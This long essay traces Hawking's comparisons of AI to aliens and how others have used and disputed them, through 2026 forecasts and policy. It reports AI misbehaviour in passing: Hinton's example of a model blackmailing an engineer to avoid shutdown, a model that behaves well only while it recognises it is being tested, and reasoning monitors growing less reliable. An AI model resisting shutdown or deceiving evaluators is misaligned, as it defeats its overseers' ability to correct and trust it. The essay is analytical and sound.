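On 19 October 2016, a month after the film, Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In his speech, *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016), he said that the rise of powerful AI would be either the best or the worst event in human history, and that nobody yet knew which. He recalled that in 2014 he "and a few others" had called for more research, and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" He mentioned neither aliens nor ants. He never explained the omission,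 though the joke about leaving the lights on would have been odd at the opening of an institute for studying the problem.

Hawking did say that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. This sounds more like the "evil AI" that the Reddit teacher dismissed than like the dam builder, who has nothing against the ants.

Hawking was still developing his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (Hawking, 2018), when he died in March 2018, according to the publisher's note. His colleagues, family and estate completed it, drawing on his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and it came out that October. The physicist Kip Thorne, an old friend, writes in the introduction that Hawking's answers on alien life and AI could not be rooted solidly in his science.

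The AI chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, largely reuses earlier texts. Near the start, Hawking says that an intelligence explosion might produce machines "whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". He had also used the snail comparison on Reddit, but here he adds that when this happens, people will need to ensure that the computers' goals are aligned with theirs. Much of the 2014 article follows, and then a single paragraph contains both the ant and alien comparisons. It goes from the dam to "We should plan ahead", then to the message from a superior civilisation saying it will arrive in a few decades.

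In the chapter, the aliens send a "text message" and the institutes are "small", which matches the Huffington Post version of the article rather than The Independent's. The chapter doesn't name Russell, Tegmark or Wilczek, so a reader who came across the comparison there would naturally assume it was Hawking's own.

The 2014 article was about how people were treating AI at the time, but in the book Hawking puts the complaint in the past, writing that the feeble reply to the aliens is more or less "what has happened with AI". He repeats that little serious research has gone on outside a few institutes, but adds, "Fortunately, this is now changing." He cites the support of Bill Gates, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who had echoed his concerns, the growing awareness of the risks among AI researchers, and the many researchers who had signed the open letter of January 2015. This is good evidence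 that the risks were getting more attention, but it doesn't show that the research was enough, and Hawking doesn't claim that it was.

The order of the paragraph matters more than the change of tense. In the 2014 version the aliens could have been friendly, because the joke was about people failing to prepare for an enormous event. In the book they appear right after the example of the flooded anthill, so they are easy to read as the dam builders. The ant example concerns what a stronger party might do to a weaker one, while the text message concerns how little people have prepared. Hawking reasonably joins the two with "We should plan ahead", but either point could be right even if the other were wrong.

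He discusses real aliens six chapters earlier, in a revised version of his 1996 lecture. He adds Breakthrough Listen but leaves out the bacteria, and he still advises against answering "until we have developed a bit further". That advice fits badly with what he said at the launch, because developing a bit further will make no difference if the other civilisation is billions of years ahead. In 2022 the publisher, Hachette, put the two chapters together in a small paperback, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*

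### The power-gap argument

Hawking never set out in full the reasoning that his warnings about aliens and AI share. It goes roughly like this:

1. One side is far more capable than the other.
2. The stronger side's goals conflict with the weaker side's interests or take no account of them.
3. The weaker side can neither resist nor bargain.
4. So the stronger side, in pursuing its goals, will harm the weaker one.

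His comparisons support different parts of it.

| Comparison | Used for | What it supports | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | Aliens | A gap in technology can end in ruin for the weaker side | The Europeans wanted land and wealth, so it isn't a case of indifference |
| Bacteria | Aliens | The gap could be enormous, and the stronger side might not care | People ignore most bacteria and couldn't get rid of them if they tried |
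| Snails | AI | The gap could be larger than the one between people and snails | It has no bearing on goals |
| Ants | AI | Harm requires no malice, and the victims cannot object | A dam destroys an anthill, not all ants |

The bacteria comparison is the weakest of these warnings. Hawking says in his last book that bacteria may live on even if human actions wipe out everything else on Earth, so a species that others value no more than bacteria might do quite well. The ants are a better illustration, but readers have to imagine a project that covers the whole planet to get from a flooded anthill to the end of humanity.

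The conclusion also doesn't follow from indifference alone, because indifference does harm only when the stronger side's activities affect something the weaker side needs. The ants die because the dam is in their valley. Omohundro's argument supplies this connection for AI, since almost any goal gives a machine some use for energy and materials, and the machine would start out on Earth, where people need them too. In his 2015 answer, Hawking doesn't explain why an alien civilisation so far ahead would do anything to Earth after reading a message from it. His argument is therefore more convincing about AI than about aliens, though he applied it to aliens first.

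Alignment is a way to make the second premise false. People will design the machines, so they have a chance to give them goals that take account of human interests, and Hawking asked researchers to work on this. We can't do the same with aliens, whose goals would have formed long before they heard of us. The closest equivalent is managing humanity's reputation, which might change how aliens act but not their goals. Baum and colleagues suggested keeping details of human biology out of messages, in case aliens used them to design a weapon, and not looking like a species that expands rapidly, in case aliens decided to stop us early.

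This is why Hawking advised silence toward aliens, since people can only try to avoid their notice, but research on AI, since people can work on its goals.

### Does power lead to harm?

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from a 2018 book. Pinker thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans like to dominate rivals and hoard resources because they evolved by natural selection, but "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that no law requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors". He likens the fear that AI will conquer us because it is cleverer to a fear that jet planes will seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

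This is a good reply to anyone who applies the Columbus comparison to AI. It is less effective against the ant comparison, because Hawking's dam builder has no wish to dominate anything, and Hawking had already accepted on Reddit that a designed AI could have any goals. Pinker doesn't discuss Omohundro's argument in the extract, but does consider a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too literally. In one example, which is close to Hawking's, an AI given the job of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town.

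Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its makers meant. He argues that understanding an instruction in context is part of intelligence.

Pinker's point about blunders conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A very intelligent machine would probably understand that its makers did not want a flooded town, but whether it cared would depend on its goals, which Pinker has just said are separate from its intelligence. His point about testing is stronger. Engineers do test things, and they would not give control of a real dam to an AI that had flooded a simulated town. But tests can miss faults, and a machine clever enough to recognise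 a test might behave well until it was over.

Pinker also doubts that people would be helpless. Without human cooperation, even a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". To build better chips, it would need factories and power plants, which take time to build. Aliens would arrive with their own ships and supplies, but an AI would at first depend on people for everything. It would become independent only as people handed things over to it, with or without its persuasion. Hawking's last comment on the subject was a joke at the end of the AI chapter, in reply to the question of whether humans can always pull the plug. People ask a computer whether there is a God, and the computer answers, "There is now," and fuses the plug.

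Baum and colleagues allowed that superior power could also do good. They thought uncooperative civilisations might tend to destroy themselves before they got very far. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested in Scientific American that alien machines need not be expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

But good intentions in general are not enough. Baum and colleagues described aliens who value all lives equally and conclude that Earth's resources could support more lives if humans weren't using them. These aliens would be impartial, and even admirable in a way, but they would still destroy us. The weaker side needs the stronger side to care about it in particular, and alignment has to make AI care about humans in this way.

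### How much human history can show

Hawking took most of his evidence about aliens from human history, which some people who study contact had warned against. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) mentions the Billingham report's warning against historical analogies and gives Hawking's remark about Columbus as a modern example of one. Harrison (2015), in *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, was more open to such analogies. He quotes the astronomer Steven Dick's view that they offer both "promise and perils", depending on how closely the old case matches the new one.

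But there is little else to go on. *History* (2018), a book chapter on contact, opens with a remark by the writer Michael Michaud that the only two methods are analogy with ourselves and probability based on human history and behaviour. Both rely on a single species. Putting numbers on the analogy doesn't help, because a count of human wars cannot show whether other species fight. *SETI in 2022* (2024) describes Caballero's attempt to estimate the number of hostile civilisations in the galaxy from humanity's record of warfare, and Taylor's rebuttal, which criticised the method.

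The case for worrying about AI depends less on history than the case for worrying about aliens. Omohundro's argument is about what helps an agent achieve a goal, so it doesn't rely on what happened after Columbus reached the Americas. It could still be wrong, for instance if people learn to build capable machines that pursue limited tasks and then stop. But researchers can build machines and see how they behave, which they can't do with aliens.

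### Whether to give up both pursuits

Before any of this, in the essay *Intelligent Machines* of 3 February 2015, Livio (2015) quoted Hawking's 2010 warning about aliens together with his 2014 statement that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Livio wrote that, taken seriously, the two warnings could even imply that people should neither search for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

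In the full text on HuffPost, Livio answered that we have almost no freedom to decide, because human curiosity is unstoppable and both efforts will therefore continue at full speed. Livio expected AI to have the advantage because it promises enormous profits, while the search for life promises none soon and usually depends on large national space agencies. Five months later, Milner put $100 million into Breakthrough Listen with no prospect of profit, so the search also attracted private money, though far less than AI did.

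Hawking opposed answering aliens but never opposed searching for them, and he wanted AI research to aim at beneficial machines, not to end, so his warnings don't imply what Livio suggested. Someone more worried than Hawking might still conclude that people should stop building more powerful AI. Curiosity may explain why people will continue, but it doesn't justify continuing or determine how they do so. Astronomers at the Breakthrough launch were as curious as anyone, yet they had decided not to transmit. Livio later accepted a condition of this kind for AI when he and Rees wrote, in *If Aliens Exist, Here's How We'll Find Them*, that our survival may depend on ensuring that AI on Earth remains "benevolent".

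## How the comparison has been used and disputed since 2019

Stuart Russell retold the comparison as an exchange of emails in *Human Compatible* (2019). A superior alien civilisation writes to warn humanity that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond on its return. Russell is criticising neglect, as he did in his 2013 talk, but more harshly than the 2014 line about leaving the lights on, which at least implied that somebody had read the message.

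The aliens in Russell's version of the comparison were due sooner than he expected superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's timeline for superintelligence as "say eighty years", which Russell thought considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. Hanson took him to mean that there was still plenty of time and that only a few people needed to look into the problem. But Russell also wrote that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing. An alien email announcing a visit in eighty years, or possibly much sooner, would have been closer to his view.

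### Harari and Hinton

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, shortened the notice in Hawking's comparison to five years. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports his remarks at a London festival that September. Harari said that if he told people an alien species was coming in five years, they would be terrified. The aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, but they would "take our power to control the world". He said people were already in this situation, except that the threat was coming from California. Harari was complaining that people were neglecting the threat, but his reason for alarm was that even kind aliens would have power over humans.

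In March 2025 Harari, in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing, spoke of the spaceships landing by 2030. Eighteen months earlier he had also put their arrival about five years away. He wasn't making a forecast, and in 2023 he had also said that people might have five, ten or thirty years left in control. His main concern in Beijing was the strangeness of AI. Leaders of AI companies had told him that they couldn't slow down because they couldn't trust their competitors, but that they could trust the superintelligent machines they were building. Harari thought they had this backwards, since people have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI.

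Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has compared AI to aliens several times, though not always to make the same point. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The Spectator, in *‘We may be history’* (2023), that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English". In this version the aliens have already arrived, rather than announcing that they are coming, and people overlook how strange the machines are because they sound familiar. The abstract of his later talk *Living with Alien Beings* suggests that people aren't more scared because they believe language models merely string words together and AIs can't have genuine desires.

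According to the host's summary of Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, Hinton thinks people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. This version makes the aliens hostile, which the 2014 article did not. It also fits badly with the remedy he proposed in the same interview, which was to give AI systems a mother's instincts toward humans, because nobody could give those instincts to an approaching fleet.

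Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that by October 2026 Hinton was saying that people were creating alien beings and had only "a couple of years to adapt". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said the month before that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. He also called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science".

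Huang has a point about the dates. In Digital Watch's interview *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton conceded that he had been wrong "by about a factor of three" when he predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He also called his risk figures "gut feelings". But his answer to Huang, that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, doesn't depend on a date. The example makes refusing look easier than it is, because a passenger can wait for another bus, while people who refuse a powerful AI also give up any medicines it might have found.

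### Summoning an alien

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the AI industry because he feared that nobody would be able to control what it was building. Jagran's Hindi newspaper report *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* (2026) gives his warning as "we are summoning an alien species". *Бывший исследователь Anthropic Коксон сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца* (Куницына, 2026), a Russian report of his interview with ABC News, adds his reason, that people don't fully understand the motives or nature of such a mind. He therefore uses the comparison mainly to stress strangeness, and secondarily neglect and power.

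Coxon's verb corrects a fault in Hawking's comparison, because it implies that the aliens come only if people call them. Krattenmaker (2026) makes a similar change in *The alien invasion of our own making*, complaining that we created the aliens and are letting them take over "without a fight".

If building superintelligence is like summoning aliens, it resembles messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). Hawking could oppose METI and still support AI research only because people can try to shape an AI's goals, so his position depends heavily on how well alignment works.

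In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls a night at the office in mid-2023, after early results had convinced him that he would see machines smarter than people in his lifetime. He and a colleague spent it "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". This is the old worry about neglect, now raised from inside a company building the machines. The essay's title, though, refers to AI's strangeness. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Pachocki describes AI as something people grow by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and says its makers don't fully understand the result.

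### Is AI alien at all?

An obvious objection is that people make AI, largely out of human writing. Dixian Siwei, a commentary account on the Chinese platform WeChat, argued the point about people making AI against Pachocki in an essay republished by 虎嗅网 as *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026). It argued that people choose the data, the optimiser and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and can switch the training off. The essay also says that calling AI "grown" lets its makers avoid responsibility, and that people may still be able to control a system nobody can interpret. According to Hinton's interviewer in 2025, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, similarly regards language models as tools and thinks people would have to design bad intentions into them.

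The second part is about what the machines learn from. A visitor from another star would share no language or history with us, but a language model has absorbed an immense amount of both. One of Hinton's own examples supports this. He was alarmed that a model had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, and he said it had learned to do so "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet". Blackmail is very human behavior, so the example counts against calling AI alien, though it is hardly reassuring.

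In Beijing, Harari replied to the point about design. He said that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so it may change radically however people designed it. This proves too little, because we cannot work out from a definition how far any actual machine will change, or in what direction.

A better reply is that human-like output need not mean human-like goals. Training adjusts a model according to what it produces, and many sets of goals could produce the same good answers in the situations training covers but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An honest clerk and a patient embezzler can likewise hand in identical accounts for years. Controlling the loss function and the data therefore does not amount to choosing the goals. Whether this matters in practice depends on how well good behaviour carries over to new situations.

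Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although advising is quite different from acting, the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

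The experiment gives some support to both sides. People can evidently shape how a model behaves in situations they didn't train it on. But the most direct method taught the model little beyond the test, and the test score alone would not have revealed this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki thinks one current way of teaching good behaviour fails in unfamiliar situations and another fails under heavy training.

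The findings undermine the assumption that a model that speaks like a person has motives like a person's, which was the mistake Hinton had in mind when he said the aliens spoke good English. They don't show that the models have alien goals, because a model that behaves well in one setting and badly in another may just be inconsistent, as people often are.

### When the aliens are machines

Some writers combine the two subjects, arguing that any aliens we meet will probably be AI. Hawking had allowed for mechanical life in 1996, and Martin Rees raised the idea at the Breakthrough Listen launch. The idea remains a popular answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a paper suggesting that aliens have handed space exploration over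 to superintelligent machines.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, assume that any civilisation that doesn't destroy itself will eventually build superhuman AI. They worry that such an AI could spread by radio. Its message would need a beacon to attract attention, pictures that teach a language, and bait, such as the promise of advanced technology. It would also contain a program and plans for a simple computer. People would build the computer and run the program, and the AI could then use Earth to send the message on. Turchin and Denkenberger think humanity is vulnerable only between inventing computers and building its own advanced AI.

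Turchin and Denkenberger nearly reverse Hawking's advice to listen but not answer. They rank an attack by message among the biggest risks and call the danger of attracting an invasion "minuscule". Their scenario requires people to run a program from an unknown sender, which they could refuse to do. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that many people might download the message many times, so one careless person would be enough. There is no evidence that anybody is sending such messages.

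The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that alien AI threatens humanity because it may try to colonise the galaxy before its rivals do, and may destroy other civilisations as a precaution. The precautionary argument is called the Dark Forest Hypothesis, after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin. It holds that no civilisation can be sure of a distant one's intentions, and a weak one may become strong very quickly, so it's safest to hide and to strike first at any others it finds.

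Naudé sets this out as a game. Earth can broadcast or stay silent, and if it broadcasts, the aliens can reply, keep quiet or strike. A strike gives Earth −1 and the aliens a positive payoff for removing a possible future attacker. Every other outcome gives both sides 0. The aliens do best by striking, so Earth does best by staying silent. But this result follows directly from the payoffs, and if the aliens valued conversation more than removing a rival, they would reply. Naudé also attributes Hawking's warning to this reasoning, but Hawking was basing it on the example of Columbus twelve years before the novel appeared.

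Naudé concludes from this that we should speed up the development of AI, since nobody has an obvious way to align an alien machine. Yet he also says that humanity has not solved alignment for its own machines, and he cites scientists who think we may meet expanding civilisations within 500 million years. Spending another century on alignment would be a negligible delay on that timescale.

### "A few decades", twelve years on

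In the 2014 article, the aliens were due to arrive in "a few decades", which would be between 2034 and 2054 if that means two to four decades. Many people close to the technology now expect something sooner. In *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as expecting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within a few years. Coxon, quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026), thought things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, wrote in November 2026 that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

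Others still expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

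| Forecast | What arrives | Date | Years after 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019 | Superintelligence | About 2099 | 85 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | 36 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 | 33 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 26 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | 16 or fewer |

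The dates refer to different milestones, and only Russell's is for superintelligence itself. Even so, the slower 2026 forecasts fit the 2014 wording well, and only the faster ones make "a few decades" look too long.

Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, support the faster forecasts. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. A working year of about 2,000 hours is a little over six doublings away, so the horizon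 would reach it in the autumn of 2028 if the trend continued.

That would be a remarkable tool for building more AI, but it would not by itself be superintelligence. The 27-hour tasks have answers that somebody can check, and a model that fails half of them still needs supervision. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI said in September its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. It is easy to read too much into this figure too, because it measures the amount of work, not its quality or originality.

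### Is anyone still just leaving the lights on?

The subject was getting plenty of attention by 2026, whatever was true in 2014. In July of that year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In October, Hinton and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures.

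In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. Dixian Siwei had made much the same objection from the Chinese side in September, arguing that audits and mandatory standards would write the leaders' advantage into law and that a country that slows down while behind never catches up. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help shape rules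 that its rivals must follow. But a rule that benefits a company may still be needed, and the benefit isn't evidence that a model is safe to train.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not just machines far beyond human ability. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

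This is a good deal more than leaving the lights on, but some of the people best placed to judge think it isn't enough. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton said that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also conceded that OpenAI's main safeguard, reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, was becoming less reliable.

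He plans to build an automated AI researcher to help with alignment. Dixian Siwei objects that this uses a machine nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding machines, though the account admits that scientists have successfully used poorly understood tools before. The plan could work if people can check the researcher's results more easily than they could produce them. But checking takes time, and even the longest wait Amodei proposes is shorter than the 3.6 months METR's time horizon takes to double.
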